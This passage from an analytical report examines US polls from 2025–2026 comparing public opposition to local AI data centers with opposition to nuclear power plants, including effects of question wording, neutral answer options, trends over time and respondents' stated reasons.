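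This is a rough calculation from four pairs of half samples, and the 54% lies outside the range of the data. But it fits the one later case available for checking. Opposition to nuclear energy was 35% in March 2025, which predicts 53% to 55% opposition to a local plant, and Gallup found 53% a year later. For 2019, when World Nuclear News' *US public opinion evenly split on nuclear* reported 49% opposed to nuclear energy, the same methods give 65% to 67% for local opposition, so Gallup would probably have recorded a peak above 63% if it had kept asking.

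### How much depends on the wording

Gallup's question also tends to produce lower opposition than other pollsters' questions. Ansolabehere found 75% opposed to a nuclear plant in February 2007, and Gallup found 59% a month later. Opinion can't have changed by 16 points in a month without a major event, so differences between the surveys must explain most of the gap.

One likely reason is the purpose clause, the part of a question that says what the facility is for. Gallup describes the plant as one of the ways to provide electricity, while Ansolabehere gave no purpose. Bolsen and Cook show how much this can matter in questions about nuclear power in general. In 2005, 64% opposed building more nuclear plants when ABC News and the Washington Post gave no reason for building them. Opposition was 48% when NBC News and the Wall Street Journal presented new plants as a way to help solve America's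 energy problems, and 43% when Gallup asked about using nuclear energy to provide electricity. The questions also differed in other ways, so the purpose clause may not explain the whole 21-point range.

Earlier questions in the survey could also have contributed. Before asking about facilities near people's homes, Ansolabehere asked how harmful each energy source was and mentioned air pollution, water pollution and toxic waste. Ansolabehere's respondents also answered online, while Gallup's answered by phone.

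The effect of stating a distance is harder to know. Rankin concluded that opposition increases when a question defines "local" as a specific distance, such as five miles. The surveys he collected support this for 1978, when 41% opposed a nuclear plant "in this area" and 55% opposed one within five miles. But in 1980, 63% opposed a plant "in this area" and 56% opposed one within five miles. The 75% in Ansolabehere's survey was for a plant up to 25 miles away, which should bother people less than one within five.

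Here are the readings from other polls and from Gallup's older question.

| Date | Poll | Distance in the question | Opposed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | Gallup, older question | 5 miles | 45 |
| October 1978 | Harris | 5 miles | 55 |
| April 1979 | Gallup, older question | 5 miles | 60 |
| January 1980 | Harris | 5 miles | 56 |
| June 1980 | Series in Rankin | "this area" | 63 |
| June 1986 | Gallup, older question | probably 5 miles | 73 |
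| June 2005 | ABC News/Washington Post | 50 miles | 64 |
| February 2007 | Ansolabehere | 25 miles | 75 |
| August 2009 | ABC News/Washington Post | 50 miles | 63 |
| March 2011 | CNN | "community" | 60 |
| March 2011 | Civil Society Institute | 50 miles | 67 |
| April 2011 | ABC News/Washington Post | 50 miles | 67 |

Five of the 12 readings are above 63%, and two are above 71%. Gallup's archive has a reading of 73% opposition to local nuclear plants, so "never above 63%" is true of one Gallup question in the six years when Gallup asked it, but not of all its polling on the subject. Jones worded the claim carefully, as the high point "since Gallup first asked the nuclear power plant question in 2001," but a reader who doesn't know about the older question could easily mistake it for an all-time record.

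The 71% is still more comparable with the 63% than with anything in the table above, because the data center question parallels the newer nuclear question. The 1986 question, which produced the 73%, offered only "against" or "not against" instead of four options, and it probably specified a distance of five miles. The 2-point difference between the 71% and the 73% therefore doesn't show which facility people disliked more. Opposition to data centers in 2026 was higher than any opposition to nuclear plants that Gallup has measured with a similar question, and it was similar to opposition to nuclear plants just after Chernobyl, as far as the two can be compared.

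Gallup asked about building a new plant, so the trend also doesn't measure how people feel about living near an existing one. Rankin noted that people who lived near a plant were more supportive of nuclear power than the general public. *Nuclear YIMBY* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2010), a pollster's article about a 2009 survey by their own firm, reported that three-fourths of people living within 10 miles of a nuclear plant would find another reactor there acceptable. People can find a reactor acceptable without favoring it, and some of those who minded most may have moved away or never moved in. Among the wider public, even most supporters of nuclear power didn't want to live within 10 miles of a plant, according to a 1999 survey covered in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*.

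### Why fewer people opposed a nuclear plant in 2026

Opposition to a local nuclear plant was 53% in 2026, 7 points below the 2001–2007 average. The margin of error is less than 5 points, so the decline is real, but it probably wasn't steady. Support for nuclear energy in general reached 62% in 2010, fell to 44% in 2016, and was back at 61% in March 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* If views of local plants followed the same pattern, opposition rose for several years after 2010 and then fell sharply.

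Support for nuclear power has also recovered on other questions. The share of people who want the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power rose from 32% in 2019 to 39% in 2021 and 46% in 2026, the highest of Gallup's five readings. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025) found 58% support for nuclear power, up 9 points since 2018.

Riffkin attributed the 2016 low to falling gas prices, which left people less worried about the energy supply and less convinced that nuclear plants were needed. She argued that accidents mattered less, because support was about the same in 2012 as it had been a few days before Fukushima. Similarly, Gallup suggested in 2025 that the inflation that began in 2021 may have helped support recover. But prices can't be the whole explanation, because support rose by 6 points between 2023 and 2025 while worry about energy was falling.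 The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and affordability of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025.

Gallup also mentioned that technology companies had pledged to greatly increase nuclear power because their AI data centers need so much electricity. The data center boom may therefore have made nuclear plants more popular while it made data centers less popular, but none of these polls tested whether the companies' plans changed opinions.

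Support for a local nuclear plant grew mostly among men. In 2005, 44% of men and 28% of women favored one, according to Carlson. In 2026, 60% of men and 31% of women did. The 16-point increase among men is well outside the margin of error of about ±9 points, while the 3-point increase among women could easily be chance. Support grew much more evenly across parties, from 46% to 56% among Republicans, from 31% to 44% among independents and from 27% to 41% among Democrats. This differs a little from the recent rise in support for nuclear energy in general, which came mainly from Republicans and independents between 2023 and 2025.

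### How much of the gap comes from nuclear power's recovery

In March 2026, 71% opposed a local data center, 18 points more than opposed a local nuclear plant. If opposition to the nuclear plant had matched its 2001–2007 average of 60%, the gap would have been 11 points. By that measure, nuclear power's recovery accounts for 7 points, or about two-fifths of the gap. With sampling error alone, that contribution could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 points.

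The answer also depends on the baseline year. Opposition to a local nuclear plant was 55% in 2006, only 2 points higher than in 2026, so the recovery since 2006 explains almost none of the gap. The recovery since 2001 or 2005 explains 10 points, more than half of it. If about 70% of Americans opposed a local nuclear plant in 2016, as the estimate above suggests, nuclear plants would have been about as unpopular that year as data centers were in 2026.

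The recovery accounts for about half of the 14-point difference in strong opposition. If strong opposition to the nuclear plant had been at its 2001–2007 average of 41%, the difference would have been 7 points.

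## How to check the result against other polls

The 18-point gap comes from a single survey. Other polls can show whether people object more to a data center than to a nuclear plant or another facility, and whether opposition to a local data center is close to 71%. A poll can match Gallup's ranking but not its level of opposition. Few polls test the ranking, but it holds up well in those that do. Polls from 2026 put opposition to a local data center anywhere from 28% to 75%.

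### Data centers against nuclear plants and other projects

The closest match to Gallup's comparison is a poll that Embold Research conducted in August 2026 for Heatmap Pro, the energy data service of the news site Heatmap. Among 2,045 registered voters, 44% supported a nuclear plant near where they live and 15% supported a data center. The nuclear figure comes from *Shocking statistic — the American public would rather have a nuclear power plant* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that reproduces a social media post about the poll. It omits the wording of the nuclear question and the share who opposed the plant. Its data center figures match the fuller account in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), and Heatmap's *Fracking Was Never as Unpopular as Data Centers* (2026) confirms the main finding that 75% opposed a data center.

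Support for the nuclear plant was almost the same as in Gallup's survey (45%), while support for the data center was 12 points lower. If 44% supported the plant, at most 56% opposed it, so opposition to the data center was at least 19 points higher. If as many voters were unsure about the plant as about the data center (10%), the gap in opposition was 29 points. Chance can't explain the 29-point difference in support, which has a margin of error of at most about ±3.3 points, assuming that the same voters answered both questions.

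A survey from the same week compared data centers with a wider range of projects. The polling firm Public First conducted it online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants the country to build more data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) gives the results for 2,007 adults. The last column of the table shows what remains after subtracting supporters and opponents.

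| Project in your community | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Took no side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New housing | 58 | 15 | 27 |
| Road or highway | 48 | 18 | 34 |
| Solar farm | 47 | 22 | 31 |
| Warehouse | 44 | 23 | 33 |
| Wind farm | 43 | 22 | 35 |
| Train station | 43 | 25 | 32 |
| Shopping mall | 42 | 26 | 32 |
| Office complex | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 35 | 33 | 32 |
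| Data center | 26 | 46 | 28 |

The data center was the only project with more opponents than supporters. Power plants and electric infrastructure came second to last, with 13 points less opposition. That category covers everything from a substation to a nuclear reactor, so we can't tell where a nuclear plant would have ranked. In Ansolabehere's 2007 survey, far more people opposed a nuclear plant than a gas plant, and a question about nuclear plants alone might well have found more than 33% opposed. The data center poll does support the broader claim that people don't react to data centers as they do to any large construction project. A warehouse is also a big, plain building, but it had 18 points more support.

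The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compares data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* compares them with factories and warehouses. Both studies are more useful for explaining opposition to data centers than for ranking it against opposition to other facilities.

No pollster appears to have asked people to choose between a data center and a nuclear plant. The ITIF survey came closest by asking about nearby land with no other viable use, which 49% preferred to leave unused and 33% preferred to use for a data center. Only 26% had said they supported a data center in their community, so at least 7% chose one without supporting one. Some people evidently dislike a project but dislike the alternative more, or don't mind the project much when the alternative is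 nothing. In Heatmap's poll, at least 29% supported the nuclear plant without supporting the data center, but most voters didn't support the plant, and their answers don't show which facility they would choose.

### How many people oppose a local data center

Three pollsters have each repeated a question about local data centers. Heatmap tells registered voters that data centers house the servers behind the internet, apps and AI, and then asks about one "being built near where you live." Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* (2026) gives Heatmap's results for August 2025 and May 2026. Politico asks about a data center within three miles of people's homes. Its January and July results appear in *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), on the election site Electoral-vote.com, and its October result appears in Politico's *Poll* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's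 Annenberg Public Policy Center compares two of its surveys about new data centers in people's area in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

In its October poll, CNBC asked about an AI data center within 10 miles, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

The table lists these results by date. "Text-to-web" means the pollster texts people a link to an online questionnaire. The last column shows the share opposed among people who took a side.

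| Poll and date | Respondents | Location in the question | Oppose (%) | Support (%) | No side (%) | Opposed, of those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus News (Heatmap), August 2025 | Registered voters | Near where you live | 42 | 43 | 15 | 49 |
| *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (Politico), January 2026 | Americans | Within 3 miles | 28 | 37 | 35 | 43 |
| Heatmap, February | 2,091 registered voters | Near where you live | 52 | 28 | 20 | 65 |
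| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Adults | In your area | 49 | 21 | 30 | 70 |
| Gallup, March 2–18 | 1,000 adults, by phone | In your area | 71 | 27 | 3 | 72 |
| Heatmap, May 15–28 | 4,118 registered voters, text-to-web | Near where you live | 71 | 21 | 8 | 77 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online | In your area | 61 | 14 | 25 | 81 |
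| *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (Politico), July | Americans | Within 3 miles | 41 | 24 | 35 | 63 |
| ITIF, August 8–12 | 2,007 adults, online | In your community | 46 | 26 | 28 | 64 |
| NationofChange (Heatmap), August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters, text-to-web | Near where you live | 75 | 15 | 10 | 83 |
| Political Wire (CNBC), October | Voters | Within 10 miles | 63 | 13 | 24 | 83 |

Several other polls found opposition to local data centers between 60% and 69%. A Decision Desk poll conducted by SurveyMonkey found 69% opposed, including 45% strongly opposed, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). In late August, YouGov published *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

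These differences are far too large to be sampling error. Heatmap's pollster and ITIF's interviewed people on almost the same days in August, but one found 75% opposed and the other 46%.

### What a neutral option does to the result

In the other polls in the table, 8% to 35% of respondents took no side, compared with 3% in Gallup's, which offered no neutral option.

Annenberg's spring survey shows most clearly how much a neutral answer option matters, because it took place at about the same time as Gallup's and also asked about construction in people's own area. It found 49% opposed, 22 points fewer than Gallup did. But Annenberg lets people answer that they neither support nor oppose new data centers, and 30% took no side. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed, compared with 72% in Gallup's survey.

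Annenberg's result would match Gallup's if about 22 of those 30 points went to opponents, 6 to supporters and 2 to "no opinion." People with a view had already split in roughly that proportion, so the neutral option could explain nearly the whole difference. This is an inference, since nobody gave both versions of the question to random halves of one sample.

Annenberg's 49% is a better guide to how many people already objected to a local data center in the spring, while Gallup's 71% better shows which way people lean when they have to decide, as in a local referendum. However, people without a firm view may not vote.

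The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults using almost the same wording as Gallup. It found 65% opposed and less than 20% in favor, so more than 15% took no side. Both opposition and support were lower than in Gallup's survey, so the lower opposition doesn't mean that people were friendlier to data centers.

Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) shows another way the answer options affect the total. In this February study for an advocacy group, 52% said they wouldn't support data centers near areas where people live. Another 8% had no general objection but didn't want one in their own community. Together they make 60%, which is the figure comparable with Gallup's, rather than the 52% the report emphasizes. Only 16% were supportive.

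### Gallup's 71% and Heatmap's 52%

Heatmap's February poll is harder to reconcile with Gallup's. It found 52% opposed (later reports give 51%), only about a month before Gallup found 71%. Support was nearly identical, at 28% and 27%. Different answer options alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because practically everyone who took no side in Heatmap's poll would have to oppose data centers.

A more reasonable assumption is that the undecided voters leaned the same way as everyone else. Of the voters who took a side, 65% were opposed. Suppose that 3% still had no opinion, as in Gallup's survey, and that the other 17% divided in the same proportion:

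52 + 0.65 × 17 ≈ 63

Opposition would then have been 63%, so the answer options account for about 11 points of the 19-point difference between the two polls. They don't explain the remaining 8 points.

Timing probably accounts for some of the gap. Among voters who took a side, opposition in Heatmap's polls rose from 65% in February to 77% in May. If the increase was steady, opposition would have risen 3 or 4 points by the middle of Gallup's interviews. That leaves 4 or 5 points, which is about the margin of error for a difference between two polls of these sizes.

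The pollsters also worded their questions differently. Heatmap mentioned the internet and apps along with AI, while Gallup said the data center would support AI. Heatmap surveyed registered voters, who read the question on a screen, and Gallup surveyed adults, who spoke to an interviewer. We can't say how many points each difference contributed, but together they are enough to explain the results even if neither pollster made a mistake.

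### Distance, the word "AI" and who answered

In October, Politico found 50% opposed to a data center within three miles, while CNBC found 63% opposed to one within 10 miles. A closer data center would presumably bother people more, so other differences between the two polls must have outweighed any effect of distance. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to ask random parts of the same sample about different distances.

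The evidence about the word "AI" is better. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes an April survey with two versions of a question about building data centers across the country. In the version that gave AI as an example of what data centers power, 55% of voters were opposed, compared with 51% in the version that said only that they store information and process data.

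The difference was larger in the ITIF survey, which named a single purpose in each question. It found 33% opposed to building more data centers in America to train AI models, and 24% opposed to building more for online banking, video streaming and photo storage. Support was 31% for the AI data centers and 42% for the others. Similarly, Meyer (2026), in *The No. 1 Reason Americans Would Support a Data Center*, reported that voters in Heatmap's October poll were much more favorable to data centers for traditional services such as streaming and GPS. Gallup's question mentions AI as the only purpose, so it probably produced somewhat more opposition than a question about data centers in general would have.

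Some wording could push people in both directions. In June, Rasmussen Reports told likely voters that the industry was building "massive data centers needed to meet the demand" from AI before asking about one in their community (*Questions*, 2026). "Massive" may put people off, while "needed" gives them a reason to accept the project.

Heatmap's use of registered voters is unlikely to explain why it found the most opposition. Registered voters tend to be older than other adults, and in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 57% of people aged 65 and over were opposed, compared with 70% of those under 30. Gallup found a smaller difference in the same direction. Registered voters may follow the news more closely, though, which could leave fewer of them undecided.

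None of this fully explains the August difference between the Heatmap and ITIF polls. Leaving out people who took no side reduces it from 29 points to 19, which is still large. ITIF's question was one of ten about local projects, including popular ones such as housing, and that may have made people more accepting, though this is only a guess.

A June poll by Milltown, reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), is also a clear outlier. It found that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one. A neutral option can't explain this, because supporters outnumbered opponents. In the same poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposed one, which fits poorly with the first result. Heatmap and Annenberg both found large majorities against local data centers around the same time, so the Milltown result shouldn't count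 for much.

### How opinion changed during 2026

Comparing polls that repeat a question avoids most of these problems, because the wording and the answer options stay the same. All three series show a large increase in opposition:

- Heatmap: 42% in August 2025, 52% in February 2026, 71% in May and 75% in August.
- Politico: 28% in January, 41% in July and 50% in October.
- Annenberg: 49% in February–March and 61% in June–July.

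Change Research found the same trend when it asked voters about building data centers across the country. Opposition rose from 14% in March 2025 to 42% in December and 53% in April 2026.

The increase in opposition reflects a loss of support, not just undecided people making up their minds. In Politico's polls, support fell by 13 points and opposition rose by 13 between January and July, while the share who took no side stayed at 35%. In Heatmap's, support fell by 28 points in a year, while the share who took no side fell by only 5.

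According to NationofChange, strong opposition to a nearby data center also grew in Heatmap's polls, from 55% of voters in May to more than six in 10 in August. The August figure (61%) is about the same as the 59% who strongly opposed a nuclear plant within 50 miles in the ABC News/Washington Post poll after Fukushima, though the questions and respondents differed. In October, Heatmap asked voters what one-time cash payment they would accept for having a data center near them. *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (Holzman, 2026) reported that most said no amount would be enough. Among those who would take the money, the median was about $10,000.

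It is less clear whether opposition was still growing in the fall. Meyer reported that support rose slightly in Heatmap's October poll, for the first time in more than a year, although more than 70% were still opposed. But Politico's October figure for opposition was its highest yet.

Gallup's 71% was therefore probably out of date by the summer. Among people who took a side in Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose from 70% in the spring to 81% in June and July. If opposition also rose by 11 points among people who took a side on Gallup's question, about 81% of all adults would have opposed a local data center by then. Support for nuclear plants shows no sign of a similar change. It was 45% in Gallup's March survey and 44% in Heatmap's August poll. It is safe to conclude that data centers face more opposition than nuclear plants and that this opposition has risen, because both findings appear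 in polls with very different questions. The exact level of opposition is uncertain. The 18-point gap may well have grown since March, but only a new survey with the same paired questions could show by how much.

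## How to tell why data centers draw more opposition

Polls with very different questions all found more opposition to data centers than to nuclear plants, but their agreement doesn't explain why. Part of the gap may come from Gallup's questionnaire, and the rest must come from what people think of the two facilities. The best way to separate these causes is an experiment that randomly gives people different versions of a question. Any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must then come from the wording. Asking people for their reasons is easier but less reliable, because people don't always know what shaped their opinion.

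### The purpose clauses

Gallup told respondents that the nuclear plant was for electricity and the data center was for AI. Each description probably widened the gap in opposition, because everyone uses electricity and some people distrust AI.

Other polls suggest that mentioning AI raises opposition to data centers by 4 to 9 points. Change Research found 4 points more opposition when its question mentioned AI, and ITIF found 9 points more opposition to data centers for AI than to data centers for banking, streaming and photo storage. Without AI in the question, Gallup might have found 62% to 67% opposed, still well above the 53% for the nuclear plant. But both polls asked about building data centers across the country, and the effect could differ for a question about people's own area. By 2026, many people would also have thought of AI as soon as they heard "data center."

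The electricity clause may matter more. In the 2005 polls that Bolsen and Cook collected, opposition to nuclear power was up to 21 points higher when the question didn't mention a purpose, although the questions also differed in other ways. If dropping the electricity clause raised opposition to a local plant by 10 points, and dropping the mention of AI lowered opposition to the data center by 9, the gap would disappear.

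That is close to a worst case, and Heatmap's August poll is evidence against it. The poll's data center question mentioned the internet and apps as well as AI, but support was still 29 points lower than for a nuclear plant. However, its nuclear question may also have described the plant's purpose in a way that raised support.

Gallup could measure both effects by including the purpose clauses for only a random half of its sample. The margin of error for the difference between the two halves would be about 8.5 points, which is too wide to detect an effect of 4 points and barely narrow enough to detect one of 9. Gallup would need about 1,300 people for each version to reduce the margin to 5 points.

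Swapping the purposes would be more informative than removing them. Some people would be asked about a data center for bank and hospital records, and others about a nuclear plant to power AI data centers. If mentioning AI made the nuclear plant much less popular, and leaving it out made the data center much more popular, AI would be a large part of why people oppose data centers. If neither changed much, people would be objecting to the data center itself.

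A large effect wouldn't make Gallup's 71% wrong, because these data centers are for AI, and a resident who opposes one for that reason still opposes it. But the gap would then partly reflect how much more people value electricity than AI, and less of it would reflect what the two facilities are like to live near.

### Questions earlier in the interview

In question 14, Gallup listed AI data centers among environmental problems, which suggests to respondents that they are one. People who say they worry about data centers may then feel that they should oppose one. Both effects would increase opposition to the data center, though they may have faded by questions 50 and 51, which asked about construction.

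The Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey suggests that any such effect was small. Among people who took a side, its result was 2 points below Gallup's. Annenberg's earlier questions may also have influenced its result, so this comparison can't isolate the effect.

Question 49, which asked what energy sources the country should emphasize, probably increased support for a local nuclear plant because it came before the question about the plant. According to Gallup (2026), 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, 25% wanted less and 26% wanted the same. People like to be consistent, and more of them had just asked for more emphasis on nuclear power than for less. Nuclear power may also have looked better beside oil and coal, which were on the same list and less popular. The close match between answers to the two nuclear questions doesn't show that the order mattered, because people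 with firm views on nuclear power would answer consistently in either order.

Both earlier questions could therefore have widened the gap, but this is conjecture because every respondent heard them before the construction questions. Gallup could test this by asking a random half of its sample about construction at the start of the interview.

Gallup also rotated the order of the two construction questions, which created an experiment that it did not report as one. About 500 people heard each question first. Comparing only those first answers would remove any influence of one question on the other. The margin of error for the gap would be about 8.5 points, still small enough to confirm an 18-point gap.

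### The reasons people gave in April

In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its panel, who regularly take its surveys, why they favored or opposed a data center in their area. They answered online in their own words. The survey included 2,054 adults, according to The Verge Today's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026).

The table shows the reasons opponents of data centers gave, with figures from Jones and The Washington Times (2026). Gallup didn't ask people to explain their views on nuclear plants, so the last column is only a judgment about whether each objection would also apply to a nuclear plant.

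| Reason for opposing a data center | Opponents who gave it (%) | Would it apply to a nuclear plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of resources | 50 | Partly |
| – Water | 18 | Yes, plants need cooling water |
| – Energy | 18 | No, a plant adds to the supply |
| Quality of life, such as traffic and loss of land | 22 | Yes |
| Cost of living | 20 | Partly, if customers pay for construction |
| Pollution, including noise | 16 | Partly, with radioactive waste as the main worry |
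| Economic impacts | 14 | Unclear |
| Negative views of AI | 14 | No |

The main categories add up to 136%, so people could give more than one reason. Two-thirds of supporters named economic benefits, including 55% who named jobs and 13% who named tax revenue.

These answers help explain why people oppose data centers, but not why they oppose them more than nuclear plants. An objection that applies to both facilities can explain the gap only if people consider it worse for data centers. Energy use and AI are the clearest differences in the table, and fewer than one in five opponents named either. If 71% of adults were also opposed in April, the 14% of opponents who cited negative views of AI were about 10% of all adults.

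Environmental concerns were the most common reason for opposing the data center, but they can't be the whole explanation. In Gallup's March survey, 52% of people who weren't worried about the quality of the environment still opposed the data center, about the same as the share of all adults who opposed the nuclear plant. Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to worry at least a fair amount about the environmental impact of AI data centers (80% compared with 59%), but the parties' opposition to the data center differed by only 12 points. Among Republicans, 39% were strongly opposed and 27% worried a great deal about the environmental impact, so at least 12% were strongly opposed without worrying a great deal.

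The reasons people give also depend on how researchers ask. In its June survey, the University of Virginia listed five factors that might have influenced people's views: quality of life, local economic effects, AI development, environmental effects and effects on local resources. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had. So about 80% or more said AI had influenced them when it was listed, while only 14% of opponents in Gallup's panel brought it up themselves. When the Virginia researchers asked an open question, opponents most often used the words "water," "resources" and "environment," much as in Gallup's results.

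### The University of Virginia's experiment

The university's National Security Institute later ran a randomized experiment that included both data centers and nuclear plants. It recruited 809 American adults with a mix of political views similar to the country's (Cole 2026, *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*). The institute's July survey of 1,991 adults, which looked at who supports data centers, was a separate study.

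The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four facilities: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. About 200 people judged each facility. Participants said how they would feel about having it within 10 miles of their home and wrote down the thoughts that came to mind. They rated how much it would benefit them, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. They also rated how opportunistic the company behind it was, meaning how willing it would be to break promises, alter facts and hurt the community to get ahead.

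Warehouses were the most popular, followed by nuclear plants, data centers and landfills. This supports Gallup's ranking, and the design avoids two weaknesses of Gallup's survey. Each person judged only one facility, so an answer about one couldn't affect an answer about another. Everyone also considered the same distance, while Gallup let people decide what "your area" meant.

Cole reports the ranking without percentages, so we can't compare the difference between data centers and nuclear plants with Gallup's 18 points. With groups of this size, a difference between two percentages has a margin of error of about 10 points. An 18-point gap would be well outside that margin, but a gap of 5 or 6 points could easily be chance.

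Whether people would accept a facility depended largely on how much they expected it to benefit their town. They expected data centers to help the country almost as much as nuclear plants, but to help their own town less than any of the other facilities, including landfills. Data centers were also the only facility whose expected benefits increased with distance from home, and were highest for the country as a whole.

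The written thoughts suggest that people also used different standards, judging warehouses and data centers mainly by their effect on the local economy and nuclear plants mainly by safety. One in three people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs, always as a good thing. Only 15% of the 200 people who judged a data center mentioned jobs (about 30 people), and one in five of these was skeptical, which is only about six people.

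People rated data center developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of company and warehouse builders the least. This would be surprising if people opposed data centers because they object to large technology companies in general, since many people associate warehouses with Amazon.

### Whether opposition is a verdict on AI

University of Virginia researchers conclude that people weigh the pros and cons of a landfill, a warehouse or a nuclear plant, but that with data centers "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." Maura Austin, one of them, was a little more cautious in Kutner (2026), *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*: "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers."

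The experiment doesn't establish why data centers draw more opposition. Random assignment can show that the type of facility affects people's reactions, but these four facilities differ in jobs, danger, water use, ownership and purpose all at once. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers would have needed to describe the same data center to everyone and vary only its purpose.

The published results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that people didn't want a data center because they expected it to bring few jobs and little benefit to their town. The university says people weigh pros and cons in this way for the other facilities. This explanation is also incomplete, because people expected even less local benefit from data centers than from landfills and still preferred the data centers.

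People may oppose data centers because they distrust the developers, or they may think badly of the developers because they don't want a data center. The experiment measured both opinions but randomized neither, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Stronger evidence that concern about AI contributes to the opposition comes from AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters. In the poll, 57% would keep a data center out of their community if it came with no AI-specific rules, and 38% would if it came with safety guardrails. AI guardrails don't address water use or noise, so the 19-point drop suggests that some people object to the AI rather than the building.

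The size of the drop is less reliable. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and mentioning a lack of rules may have made the first option sound worse than an ordinary data center. If the same people answered both versions, they could also have guessed what the pollster was looking for.

Milltown's May survey of 6,872 registered voters found that views of data centers and views of AI were closely associated, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026). The association doesn't establish the headline's causal claim, because a fight over a local data center could also turn someone against AI, and distrust of big companies could lead someone to dislike both.

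The same survey casts doubt on one alternative explanation, that opponents are reacting to data centers they have lived near. Axios reported that only 8% of opponents knew of one near their home. It also cited a Pew Research Center finding that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views. Most opponents must therefore be reacting to what they have heard or expect. That could be news about AI, but it could just as well be about wells running dry and rising electric bills.

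Annenberg's surveys provide the best evidence that views of AI don't fully explain the opposition. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026, while views of AI stayed about the same, so those views alone can't have caused the increase. People might have begun to connect data centers with their existing doubts about AI, but something else must have led them to do so.

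Polls about compensation give mixed evidence on whether people object to AI on principle or to a data center's local drawbacks. If the objection were to AI on principle, money shouldn't change many minds. In the University of Virginia's June survey, people who didn't support a local data center would change their minds for a median one-time tax rebate of $10,000, though 22% would require more than $1 million. That looks more like a dispute about local drawbacks. But in Heatmap's October poll, most voters said no amount would be enough. Neither poll reported how much money people would want in exchange for accepting a nuclear plant, which would help show whether data centers are unusual in this respect.

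### Quality of life in the Harvard–MIT survey

A November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, run by researchers at Harvard and MIT, led to nearly the opposite conclusion from the Virginia experiment. Ansolabehere designed the survey and also ran the 2007 one about power plants near people's homes. According to Harvard's Salata Institute, he found that people judge data centers as they do other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens.

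Survey respondents said whether they would support four kinds of facility in their area. Their answers were converted into a score from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, with 0.5 as neutral. E-commerce warehouses scored 0.61, automobile factories 0.57, data centers 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37. About 40% supported a data center and 32% opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*.

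People also said how they expected a large facility to affect their area. For a data center, 66% expected higher electricity prices and 58% expected more pollution. But nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth. Ansolabehere then looked at which of these beliefs best predicted support.

People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones. But people who expect higher prices may also expect more pollution or fewer jobs, and those beliefs affect support too. When Ansolabehere used a statistical model to hold the other beliefs constant, the estimated effect of price expectations fell by about half. Only 8% of the sample, about 80 people, expected lower prices, so even the original 36-point difference has a margin of error of roughly ±12 points.

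The best predictor of opposition was whether people thought the facility would make life in their community better or worse. Axios reported that this mattered twice as much as electricity prices, while the Salata Institute said it mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

Electricity prices mattered much less even though two-thirds of people expected them to rise. A common worry doesn't necessarily decide whether people oppose a data center. Since only 32% opposed one, at least half of the people who expected higher prices didn't. Quality of life was also a less common concern than the environment or energy costs in Pew's January 2026 survey, which *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about data centers, cites. In that survey, 39% thought data centers were bad for the environment, 38% thought they raised home energy costs, and 30% thought they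 made life worse for people nearby. *The Infrastructure Divide* describes the research on public opinion about data centers as still limited.

"Quality of life" is also a vague explanation. It can include noise, traffic, jobs and pollution, so it overlaps with the other factors in the model. It is also close to a summary of whether someone wants the facility at all, because a person who opposes a data center for any reason, including distrust of AI, is likely to say it would make the community worse. The five effects in the model did not include attitudes to AI, so the survey can't show whether those attitudes matter less than quality of life.

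The survey included no nuclear plant, so it provides no direct evidence about the gap. It also took place before most of the increase in opposition. The public may have seen data centers as fairly ordinary industrial projects in late 2025 and as something more unusual in 2026. That would fit the difference in responses about jobs. Nearly two-thirds of people in the Harvard–MIT survey expected long-term jobs, while few in the Virginia experiment mentioned jobs. But people in the Harvard–MIT survey were asked directly about jobs, while those in the Virginia experiment had to bring them up themselves, so the difference could come from the method.

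### Large buildings that serve distant customers

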